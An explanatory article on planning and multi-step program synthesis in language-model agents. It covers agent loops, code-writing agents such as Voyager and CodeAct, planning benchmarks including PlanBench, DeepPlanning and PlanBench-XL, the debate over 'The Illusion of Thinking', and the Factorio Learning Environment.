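# Long-term planning and multi-step program synthesis in language-model agents

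## What planning and program synthesis mean for a language-model agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own it cannot open a file, move a robot arm or order stock for a shop. A language-model agent runs the model in a loop with ordinary software that can do such things. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses again. Researchers have built such agents for robots, video games, websites and software development, and some now work on one goal for hundreds or thousands of steps.

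Two older branches of computer science are relevant to that kind of work. Automated planning is choosing and ordering actions to reach a goal. Program synthesis is getting a computer to write a program that meets a stated requirement. The two overlap heavily in language-model agents because many of these agents act by writing code, and code that carries out twenty actions in order is also a plan for those actions.

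### The agent loop

The *harness*, or scaffold, is the software around the model. It assembles the model's input, carries out actions, keeps records and determines when the agent stops. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, and an *observation* is what it returns.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's software agent, handles one small job. A user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

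1. The harness builds a prompt. It holds general instructions, a list of tools (among them a shell for running commands and a tool for updating a written plan), the folders that the agent may write to, and the request.
2. The model returns some reasoning and a tool call: run `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file.
3. The harness runs the command and appends the reasoning, the call and the printed file to the prompt.
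4. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, which can now ask for something else, such as reading the source code or writing the diagram into the file.
5. When the model returns a message for the user and no tool call, the loop stops.

In Bolin's example, the user then objects that the diagram lacks the bike shed, and the loop starts again with the whole history in the prompt, so the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) for one call, and hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Past a set threshold, Codex compacts the history by replacing it with a shorter list of items that represents it.

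Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) express the loop in symbols in *ReAct*. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given context. The context is the record so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). In the README job, o₁ is the request, a₁ is the `cat` command and o₂ is the text of the file. ReAct's one addition to this older scheme was to enlarge the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, so that the model could also produce a "thought". A thought changes the context but does not affect the environment.

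With one or two worked examples in the prompt, ReAct beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The reason is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts and traced the performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, not to the mixing of thoughts with actions. Both results concern models that learned the format from a few examples in a prompt, so they are weak evidence about later models. The format has lasted, though. The reasoning in step 2 of the Codex job is a thought in ReAct's sense.

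### Plans, fixed and revised

In their textbook on acting, planning and learning, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso define a plan as an organised set of actions that may lead, "according to predictions", to a desired goal. To make these predictions, a planner needs some model of what each action will do. A plan must usually also meet constraints, such as a budget, a deadline or a folder that the agent may not touch.

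In *A plan*, LaValle (2020) first defines a plan as a sequence of actions, then broadens the definition. If future states are unpredictable, the plan can give an action for each state that might arise, which makes it a policy. If the agent also cannot measure the state, its action has to depend on the information it has received so far, which LaValle calls an information state. The context cₜ fits that description well, so a language model in a loop is already following a policy, whether or not it writes a plan down. When it does write one, as Codex can, the plan becomes part of the context, and later steps may follow it or depart from it.

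A plan can also depend on time. *Defining a plan* writes a stage-dependent plan as u = π(x, k), where the action u depends on the state x and the stage k. In a 100-day test, a shop with $500 and empty shelves should probably restock on day 5 and do nothing on day 100, even though the state is the same.

An agent can fix its plan in advance, which Ghallab and colleagues call open-loop, or revise it after each observation, which they call closed-loop. In Yao and colleagues' cooking example, a fixed recipe fails if the kitchen has no salt, while a cook who checks the cupboard can switch to soy sauce. Ghallab and colleagues consider a complete plan feasible where the environment is predictable, as on a production line, and necessary where actions are costly, risky or irreversible. In open environments they expect plans to fail and treat replanning as normal. Their general compromise is the receding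 horizon, in which the agent plans some way towards the goal, performs one or more of the planned actions, looks at the result, and plans again. The weakness is that the agent can end up where it can no longer reach the goal. For example, an agent that plans only three purchases ahead may spend the money it needed for the tenth.

### Four meanings of "long"

In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that the field conflates a task's horizon, a model's context length and a system's memory. A fourth quantity, the time a person needs for the task, comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do.

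| Quantity | What it measures | What it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | Dependent steps between start and finish | The task and its environment |
| Human time | How long a skilled person takes | The task, given who did the timing |
| Context length | How much text the model can take into account in one call | The model |
| Memory | Whether information from one step or session is still available later | The whole system |

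Task length, context window size and lasting memory can vary independently. A harness that summarises aggressively can carry a long task through a short context window, though it may lose an important detail. A model with a very large context window has no lasting memory if every session starts blank. A chatbot that stores a user's preferences has memory even if it is never given a long task.

Human time needs the most care to interpret. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people (or 1,000 parallel calls to a model) could split the work. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Human time is also different from the agent's running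 time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR's "time horizon" is a score for an agent, measured in human time. It is different from the task horizon in the table and from the planning horizon of a receding-horizon planner.

The number of steps a task takes depends on how much an agent can do in one action. Restocking a shop with twenty products takes twenty actions if the agent can order only one product at a time, but one action if it can submit a program with a loop. Step counts are therefore comparable only when the agents had the same interface. Chen and colleagues' definition, which treats the horizon as a property of the task and its environment and not of the system attempting it, does not quite remove this problem.

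### Program synthesis and the three uses of code

*Program Synthesis*, by Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, defines its subject as automatically finding a program that satisfies the user's intent, expressed as some form of specification. According to *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026), the field has sought programs that are correct by construction since Church posed his synthesis problem in the 1950s. In one branch, the specification is a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually hold, and the synthesiser derives a finite-state machine guaranteed to satisfy it. A language model's output has no such guarantee, so the user has to check it.

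Agents usually work from a looser specification as well. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes the agent's version of the task as writing a program from a specification document so that it passes a test suite. The agent writes the program, runs the tests, reads the failures and revises. This is workable, but it gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof because tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

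Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, separate the code that an agent delivers from the code that it uses along the way, to act or to represent its environment. (They also count code for reasoning, such as a script that does a calculation.) Suppose an agent runs a shop:

- **Code as action.** The agent submits a program that reorders every product with fewer than ten units left. The program is good if the shop ends up in the intended state.
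- **Code as a model of the environment.** The agent writes a function that takes a price and the day of the week and returns predicted sales. It can then try out prices without losing customers. The function is good if its predictions match what happens.
- **Code as the finished product.** The owner asks for bookkeeping software. The program is good if it meets the owner's requirements, including after the agent has gone.

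An agent's success rate in one use is weak evidence of how well it will do in the others. It can restock competently using throwaway scripts that no owner would accept as software. It can also write well-built software based on a false belief about how customers behave.

### What code adds to an action

The restocking program might look like this in Python:

```python
def reorder(item, level):
    short = level - stock(item)
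    if short > 0:
        buy(item, short)
    assert stock(item) >= level

for item in catalogue():
    reorder(item, 10)
```

The loop covers the whole catalogue in one action. The variable `short` carries a result from one line to the next, so the model does not have to copy a number out of its context. The function `reorder` can be reused next week. The assertion halts the program if the shelf is not full afterwards, so a failure that would have gone unnoticed produces an error message. In an interactive session, or read-eval-print loop, the variables and functions persist from one submission to the next. The Factorio Learning Environment, built on a factory-construction game, gives agents this kind of interface.

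The idea took shape in three projects between 2022 and 2024. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a model write Python for robots. Earlier language-model planners produced lists such as "pick up coke can, move a bit right, place coke can", which work only if the robot already has a skill for moving things a bit right. The *Code as Policies* model instead wrote code that read the gripper's position and added 0.1 to one coordinate. It could also write feedback loops, such as moving sideways until the camera detected an apple. On simulated table-top tasks with unfamiliar instructions and objects, the code-writing system succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 64% for a planner that wrote its steps in English. The paper called these tasks long-horizon, though a typical one was to put blocks in matching bowls.

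*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building tools, and let the agent keep the programs it wrote. GPT-4 proposed a task and wrote a JavaScript program for it. The harness ran the program and returned the game's feedback and any error messages, and GPT-4 revised the code, for up to four rounds. If a second GPT-4 instance judged the task complete, the harness added the program to a skill library. For each new task, it fetched the five most relevant skills, so later programs could call earlier ones. Voyager found 63 distinct items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the baselines, which the team had adapted from text-only tasks.

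The library's contribution to that is less clear than the headline suggests. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs with the library and in none without it. But on four new tasks in a fresh world, the version without a library still succeeded in 11 of 12 runs. It needed 26 to 36 rounds on average, against 18 to 21 for the full system, so the reusable code mostly made the agent faster on those tasks.

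The most direct comparison of action formats is the CodeAct study by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. They gave 17 models the same tools in three formats: Python, JSON (a structured data format) and plain text. On 82 tasks that needed several tools, Python gave the best or joint-best success rate for 12 of the models. The strongest, a GPT-4 version, solved 74.4% with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and needed about two fewer turns with Python. No open model passed 16% in any format, so the comparison gives little evidence about weak models. One closed model, claude-instant-1, did clearly better with JSON. Codex has since combined JSON and code. Its tool call is a JSON object that contains a shell command.

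Code can also fail in its own ways. The least harmful failure is a call to a function that does not exist, which Voyager's GPT-4 sometimes made, because an error message comes back at once. False beliefs about the environment do more harm. GPT-4 kept trying to burn cobblestone as fuel, which Minecraft does not allow. In the shop program, suppose that deliveries arrive the next morning. The first order goes through, but the shelf is still empty, so the assertion fails and the program halts. An agent that reads the error and just reruns the program will order the same goods twice. A long program is also a small open-loop plan, because the model receives no feedback until the program ends unless the code checks and reports along the way.

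Physical environments make this worse. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation that involves images and other media, attributes the main difficulty to the mismatch between discrete, symbolic code and a robot's movements, which are continuous, partly random and affected by calibration and contact. For example, a command to close the gripper can run without error even though the object slips out.

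A run without errors is therefore poor evidence that the agent reached its goal, so something else has to check the result. In Voyager, the second GPT-4 instance did this, and when Wang and colleagues removed it, the number of items found fell by 73%. It sometimes made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

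## Checking plans against a formal validator

The cleanest way to test planning is to remove the agent loop. The model gets a complete description of a small world and writes the whole plan at once, with no feedback to help it correct mistakes along the way. A validator, a program that applies the world's rules mechanically, then accepts or rejects the plan, so nobody has to judge whether it looks sensible.

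### States, actions and a worked example

In classical planning, a *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has *preconditions*, which are facts that must hold before it can run, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true (add effects) or false (delete effects). A planning problem consists of the available actions, an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts to bring about. Researchers usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

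In symbols, an action a can run in state s only if pre(a) ⊆ s. The next state is then

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

A plan is valid if every action can run when its turn comes and the final state contains every goal fact.

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which one hand moves blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, gave GPT-4 this problem: red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and blue and orange are on the table. The goal is to have orange on red. Four steps are enough:

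| Step | Action | Preconditions | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange and clear; hand is empty | Hand holds yellow; orange is clear |
| 2 | Put down yellow | Hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table and clear; hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Orange is on the table and clear; hand is empty | Hand holds orange |
| 4 | Stack orange on red | Hand holds orange; red is clear | Orange is on red; hand is empty |

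If the plan leaves out "put down yellow", the first action still works, but the new second step, "pick up orange", fails because the hand is holding yellow. A plan can also fail after every action has worked if the goal facts are missing at the end, as would happen if the model stopped after putting yellow down. GPT-4's actual six-step plan needlessly moved red to the table first, but it was valid and counted as a success.

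### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

PlanBench's main test set has 600 Blocksworld problems, each with three to five blocks and a shortest solution of 2 to 16 steps. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them. Fast Downward, a classical planner that searches through possible states, solves all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

Stacking blocks is a familiar activity, so a model might produce a correct plan from everyday associations without using the stated rules. PlanBench therefore includes versions in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of actions, facts and objects. The rules and solutions stay the same, so the renaming makes no difference to a classical planner. A model that works from the rules alone should do equally well on every version.

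In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that every ordinary language model they tested solved fewer than 5% of the renamed problems. Even when the prompt explained what each new name stood for, GPT-4 solved only 10%.

In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, improved on earlier results. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar gap in Logistics, a package-delivery domain, where the model solved 94% of problems with plain names and 52% of those without. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 100 impossible problems, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54.

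Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) later ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and updated it in 2026. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL, a standard validator, checked the plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best of three classical planners, with 30 minutes per task, solved 234.

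| Model | Test | Plain names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | PlanBench Blocksworld | 34.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | PlanBench Blocksworld | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | PlanBench Blocksworld | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5 | Competition domains | 56.9% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Competition domains | 68.1% | 64.2% |

Scores within a column aren't comparable because the two tests differ too much in difficulty. The gap within each row is more informative, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it has shrunk to four percentage points.

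*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) isolated the effect of names by scrambling more and more of them in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. The success rate of an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, so names matter. But people would probably also find the puzzle harder if every word in it were nonsense, and nobody would conclude that they cannot plan. The number of renamed problems a model still solves is better evidence of planning than the size of the drop.

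Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, even when their names were scrambled, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. But on the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks with scrambled names than with plain ones, which means recognition cannot explain most of its success.

Classical planners still have some clear advantages. They solved about twice as many tasks as Gemini in Rovers, a domain about coordinating planetary vehicles, and they typically need only seconds on one processor core. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted valid plans of any length. Classical methods are still well ahead at finding the shortest plan, which is a harder problem. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) examines that problem and treats the gap on standard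 tasks as largely closed.

### Can a model plan, or only propose?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models cannot plan by themselves but are good at suggesting plans for something else to check. The poor early scores supported this influential position.

The argument starts from how an ordinary language model works. The time it takes depends on the length of its answer and not on the difficulty of the problem, so it cannot be searching harder when a problem is harder. On this view it retrieves text that resembles a plan. Asking the model to criticise its own plan does not reliably help either. But models do hold a great deal of rough knowledge about what actions might be useful. The LLM-Modulo framework uses that knowledge and leaves correctness to external software:

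1. The model proposes a plan.
2. A sound verifier, meaning one that never accepts an invalid plan, checks it.
3. If the plan fails, the harness returns the error to the model, for example "pick up orange: the hand is not empty".
4. The model tries again, until a plan passes or the attempts run out.

Any plan the loop returns is valid by the verifier's rules, but the loop may not return one. In earlier tests that Valmeekam and colleagues cite, it solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems and 70% of a set of Logistics problems.

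The claim that models cannot plan has become hard to defend. Its main premise does not hold for reasoning models, which can spend more computation on harder problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, wrote far more reasoning when the names were scrambled. Valmeekam and colleagues put o1 in a new category, the "large reasoning model", which preserves the original claim about ordinary language models but makes it largely irrelevant to current ones. The claim is also hard to reconcile with a system that solves more competition tasks than the competition's winners.

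A practical objection to LLM-Modulo is that a sound verifier needs a formal description of the domain, and anyone who has one in PDDL can often give it directly to a classical planner. The best reply is that many requirements, such as staying within a budget or avoiding overlaps in a timetable, are easy to check but hard to plan for. Language models can also help write the formal description. LLM-Modulo is therefore most useful in the many domains that have partial checks but no complete planning model, such as software development, where tests provide the checks.

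The advice to check plans externally has held up much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and its answers come with no guarantee that a given plan is valid. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to tell valid plans from invalid ones, so their experiment was itself one round of proposing and checking.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A second argument, about length, began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. The paper tested reasoning models on four puzzles: Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Checker Jumping and Blocks World. The researchers could make each puzzle larger without changing its rules, and a simulator checked every move.

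In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disc can move at a time, and a larger disc can never sit on a smaller one. Let T(n) be the smallest number of moves. Before the largest disc can move, the other n − 1 discs must all be on the spare peg, which takes T(n − 1) moves. The largest disc then moves once, and the others take another T(n − 1) moves to join it. So

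T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1.

Adding 1 to both sides gives T(n) + 1 = 2(T(n − 1) + 1). T(n) + 1 is 2 for one disc and doubles with each added disc, so T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. In Tower of Hanoi, it reached zero by about ten discs. As puzzles neared that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although their token limits allowed more. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt barely helped.

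The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later said the paper began as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its objections deserve an answer.

One objection was that the models ran out of tokens. Apple allowed 64,000. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, a ten-disc solution takes roughly 10,000, well within the limit, while a thirteen-disc solution takes about 82,000 and cannot fit. Failures at thirteen discs or more are therefore not evidence about reasoning, but the limit does not explain the failures at ten. Some models did stop early and write that the pattern continued, which a move checker scores the same as a wrong move. Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program to print the fifteen-disc solution. This shows that they could reproduce the procedure, although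 it is a textbook exercise that was surely in their training data.

The other objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. River Crossing is impossible with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet Apple's test wrongly included such cases and counted them as failures. In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated parts of the study in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When given only solvable versions, models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs. They still struggled with Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages.

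The narrower finding still holds that reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes when they wrote out long sequences of moves, even when they had the procedure in front of them. They failed more at executing a known plan than at finding one. The idea of a general ceiling no longer holds, because GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps without tools in the competition tasks, longer than the ten-disc solution. This was a single plan in an easy domain about lifts, but it is enough to refute a fixed limit at that length.

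The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi, which follows a simple repeating rule, but fail an 11-move River Crossing, which requires the solver to look ahead.

### What a valid plan leaves untested

A validator checks a plan only against the world described in the problem file. A valid plan for restocking the shop from the previous section assumes that the file lists the true stock levels, that prices will not change and that every order will arrive. An agent in a real shop has to find out what is on the shelves, because part of the state is hidden. It also has to adapt if a supplier raises its prices, and notice and recover if an order goes missing.

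PlanBench includes a small replanning test in which a block moves unexpectedly partway through a plan. GPT-4 produced a valid new plan in 48.1% of cases, but the prompt announced the change, so the model didn't have to detect it. Two benchmarks from 2026 go further.

#### DeepPlanning: finding the facts first

In *DeepPlanning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask agents to plan trips and shopping baskets from information they must look up. The benchmark has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. For each travel task, the agent has nine search tools and a database averaging 7,708 records, and it must return a minute-by-minute itinerary with costs. The agent can discover some constraints only by searching, such as a museum that is closed on the planned day or a flight with two seats left for a party of four.

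A language model first converts the written itinerary into a structured form, and a mistake there could count against the agent. Code then scores the itinerary on eight aspects of feasibility, including opening hours, travel times and arithmetic, and separately checks whether it meets all of the user's personal requirements. A trip counts as fully correct only if it passes every check. In shopping tasks, the agent's basket must match the single best basket exactly.

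In the original *DeepPlanning* results of January 2026, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting led with 44.6% of tasks fully correct, averaged over the two domains. In March, Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the benchmark, corrected some errors in the shopping answer key, and the same model's score rose to 48.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 led that month's leaderboard with 58.9%. The leaderboard has no scores for the frontier models released since then, so it gives only a dated lower bound on what agents can do.

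In travel, which of the two agents ranks higher depends on the score used. GPT-5.2 averaged 88.5% on feasibility and met all the personal requirements in 83.3% of tasks, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 with 86.1% and 80.3%. But only 35.0% of GPT-5.2's trips were fully correct, against 61.5% of Claude's, and this score matters more to a traveller who needs an itinerary that works. If the nine checks failed independently, GPT-5.2 would get about 0.885⁸ × 0.833, or 31%, of trips fully right, close to its actual result. The same calculation gives 24% for Claude, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer trips.

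Zhang and colleagues also examined 140 failed runs by the older Claude Opus 4.5. The most common problems concerned the plan as a whole, such as overlapping activities or a poor combination of products and coupons. DeepPlanning doesn't carry out the finished itineraries, so it doesn't test them against disruptions such as a late train.

#### PlanBench-XL: when the tools fail

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests recovery more directly. It comes from a different team than the original PlanBench and works quite differently. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, and the agent sees only the tools its searches return. In one task, the agent is given a shipment number and must find when a refund was completed. It has to get from the shipment to the order, then to the return request, the internal review, the refund transaction and finally the time. Every task needs at least five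 tool calls, and the main score is the share of correct final answers.

Without added faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77.1% of questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 51.9%. The researchers then replaced useful tools with ones that returned an error, gave a wrong value without warning or did a slightly different job, always leaving at least one route to the answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to around 30% when only one route was left, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest. Wrong values given without warning did the most harm, presumably because nothing prompted the agent to look for another route.

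Even in the version without added faults, agents rarely recovered from an unhelpful step. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, took an unhelpful step and never made progress again. For 78.0% of the unhelpful calls in the failed runs that Liu and colleagues analysed, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped. In the version with faults, telling agents to keep exploring after a wrong answer raised most models' scores by less than five percentage points.

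Some newer results suggest that finding the right tools is the main obstacle. Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani (2026), in *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*, tested three models from later in 2026 on a sample of 75 tasks. Given only the tools each task required, GPT-6 Luna solved 76% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash solved all of them. When the agents had to find those tools among 1,897, no combination of model and search method exceeded 38.7%. These scores are not comparable with the 77.1% above, because Mazhar and colleagues used a different search system and also required the agent to call all the expected tools correctly.

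A low score on PlanBench-XL may reflect poor search results as well as poor planning. In a run of all 327 tasks with GPT-6 Luna, the best search method found a complete set of tools for only 83. The agent succeeded in 81.9% of those 83 tasks.

The benchmark's tools only look up information, so a wrong call wastes a turn but does no lasting damage. Recovery is harder for an agent that has spent its money or used up its materials.

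## The Factorio Learning Environment, where agents act by writing programs

Factorio is a video game about building factories. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) turns it into a test for language-model agents. The agent plays by sending Python programs to a running copy of the game and reading what they print, with no screen or mouse. To do well, it has to plan a factory and write code that works. Its mistakes last, so a badly placed machine stays where it is, possibly in the way of the next one, until the agent removes it.

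### How the game works

The player starts on a huge map with deposits of iron ore, copper ore, coal, stone and oil, and works towards launching a rocket. Drills dig up ore, furnaces smelt it into metal plates, and assembling machines turn the plates into parts. Conveyor belts carry items, and inserters, which are small mechanical arms, move items between belts, machines and chests. Many machines need electricity, so the player has to build a pump, a boiler and a steam engine.

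A player can dig and craft by hand, but this soon becomes too slow. Hopkins and colleagues estimate that basic electronic circuits, which every player needs early on, take at least ten machines to make. A single rocket component takes more than 60 linked machines that make over 1,000 items a minute. One misaligned machine can stop the whole factory.

Early choices affect what is possible later. Laboratories consume manufactured "science packs" to unlock better machines, so research uses up output now but increases it later. Layout involves a similar trade-off, because a tight cluster of machines is quick to build but may leave no room for the belts that the next product needs.

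The environment keeps the game's cliffs but leaves out some other features. The 2025 preprint lists trains and delivery robots among them, and noddybear, a member of the team, confirmed in *Show HN* that the game's hostile creatures are absent too.

### The Python interface

The agent has 23 basic methods, or ready-made functions. Ten of them observe. For example, `nearest` finds the closest deposit of a resource, and `get_entities` lists the machines in an area. The other thirteen act, by moving the player's character, crafting an item, placing a machine or loading it with fuel. A short program might look like this:

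```python
ore = nearest(Resource.IronOre)
move_to(ore)
drill = place_entity(Prototype.BurnerMiningDrill, position=ore)
insert_item(Prototype.Coal, drill, 5)
sleep(10)
print(drill.status)    # the status when the drill was placed
drill = get_entity(Prototype.BurnerMiningDrill, drill.position)
print(drill.status)    # the status now
```

Most methods return a typed object, a bundle of labelled data about one kind of thing. A drill's object holds the drill's position, the direction it faces, its fuel, the spot where it drops ore and its status, such as "working" or "no fuel". The object records the drill's state at the moment of the call and doesn't update as the game moves on, so the first `print` above gives the status from before the coal went in. The program has to query the game again to get the current status.

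This rule is easy to forget. The sample program in *Environment Overview*, part of the project's documentation, places a drill, waits ten seconds and asserts that the drill is working, without taking a new snapshot. The assertion therefore checks old information, according to the rule on the same page.

The agent sees only what its program prints, plus any error message. Printing every object fills the context, but printing very little may hide a stalled machine. An impossible action, such as placing a machine on an occupied tile, stops the program with a message about what went wrong. The lines before it have already taken effect, so if line 30 of a 40-line program fails, the agent is left with a partly built factory.

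The agent has to query the game for facts such as which tiles are free and keep track of the facts it has changed, whereas a PlanBench problem lists the facts about its starting state.

Hopkins and colleagues used a simple harness. Before submitting each program, which counted as one step, the model received a description of the methods, a guide with code examples and a record of its earlier programs and their output. The record held the latest 32 steps in full, and a 1,024-token report summarised everything older, which was more than 99% of the history by the end of a 5,000-step run.

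An agent can work around this because variables persist in the Python session. It could store the position of every furnace in a list and read it back 2,000 steps later, provided it still has a record that the list exists.

### Lab-play and open-play

In lab-play, the agent gets a stock of machines and materials, with all research unlocked, and must build a factory for one product. The March 2025 preprint has 24 of these tasks. The easiest is iron ore, which takes at most two machines, and one of the hardest is the utility science pack, which takes close to 100. The version that Hopkins and colleagues published at the NeurIPS 2025 conference has 33 tasks in three settings, so percentages from the two versions are not comparable. All the lab-play figures below come from the 24-task version.

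The quota is 16 items a minute for solid products and 250 units a minute for fluids. Hopkins and colleagues based the fluid quota on relative value. In the game, iron ore is worth 3.1 points and crude oil 0.2, so they calculated 16 × 3.1 / 0.2 = 248 and rounded up to 250.

After each step, the harness measures the factory's output over 60 seconds of game time, during which the agent may not intervene. The agent has 128 steps and passes if the factory meets the quota after any one of them. This rule is generous, since an agent that meets the quota at step 70 still passes if it breaks the factory at step 71.

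In open-play, the agent starts on a newly generated map with the instruction to build the largest factory possible, and it has 5,000 steps. One measure of progress is milestones, which count the kinds of item the agent has made and the technologies it has researched. The other is the production score, the total value of everything the factory has made and not used up:

PS(t) = Σᵢ V(i) × (Pᵢ(t) − Cᵢ(t)).

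Here Pᵢ(t) is the number of items of type i the factory has produced by time t, Cᵢ(t) is the number it has consumed, and V(i) is the value of one item of that type. When the factory turns plates into gears, the plates' value is subtracted from the score and the gears' value is added, so the same iron is never counted twice.

Raw materials have fixed values. A manufactured item is worth the value of its ingredients multiplied by 1.025ⁿ⁻², where n is the number of ingredients, plus a term for the energy its recipe uses. If an item has several recipes, the one that gives the lowest value is used. Processing therefore usually adds value. In an example from the preprint, a factory's raw materials alone were worth 224 points, and the 40 plastic bars it made from them in a minute raised the score to 352.

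Research gets more expensive at a steady rate. Hopkins and colleagues approximate the resource cost of research tier N as

C[N] = 1000 × 2^(N−1).

Tier 1 requires 1,000, tier 2 requires 2,000 and tier 10 requires 512,000. The tiers before N require 1000 × (2^(N−1) − 1) in total, so tier N requires 1,000 more than all the earlier tiers together. A factory with constant output would take twice as long on each tier as on the one before. To complete tiers at a steady pace, the agent has to keep doubling the factory's output.

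The production score has no ceiling because nothing in the game ends production. Some technologies can be researched repeatedly for further bonuses, so there is always a use for more resources, and output can grow from about 30 items a minute to millions a second. In lab-play, however, a model can't improve its score once it solves all 24 tasks.

The step limit and the missing late-game machines restrict how far an open-play agent can get. The score keeps rising as long as the machines run, and the limit applies to steps, not game time, so an agent might gain points just by waiting. Milestones are a useful check on that.

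### A gear-wheel factory, step by step

The Factorio Learning Environment team's notes on version 0.3 include an agent's programs for one lab-play task, building a factory that makes 16 iron gear wheels a minute. To generate electricity, the agent first finds water, places a pump, a boiler and a steam engine, connects them with pipes and puts 20 pieces of coal into the boiler. After five seconds, it takes a fresh snapshot of the engine and asserts that its energy is above zero.

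It then works out, in comments in its code, how many machines it needs. Each gear takes two iron plates, and a furnace makes each plate from one piece of ore, so making 16 gears a minute takes 32 plates and 32 pieces of ore. An electric drill digs 30 pieces a minute, enough for only 15 gears, just below the quota, so the agent places two drills.

The agent puts an electric furnace under each drill but doesn't check that the furnaces are fast enough. They are, because in the standard game an electric furnace can smelt 37.5 pieces of iron ore a minute, and each one here receives only 30.

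| Stage | Needed per minute | What the agent places | Capacity per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 32 ore | 2 electric drills | 60 ore |
| Smelting | 32 plates | 2 electric furnaces | 75 plates |
| Assembly | 16 gears | 1 assembling machine | 90 gears |

The slowest stage limits the factory's output. The drills supply 60 pieces of ore a minute, which become 60 plates and then 30 gears. The assembling machine could make 90 gears a minute, but it would need 180 plates. In theory, the factory can make nearly twice its quota, as long as the inserters keep up. To meet the quota, the single inserter that feeds the assembling machine has to move 32 plates a minute, or about one every two seconds.

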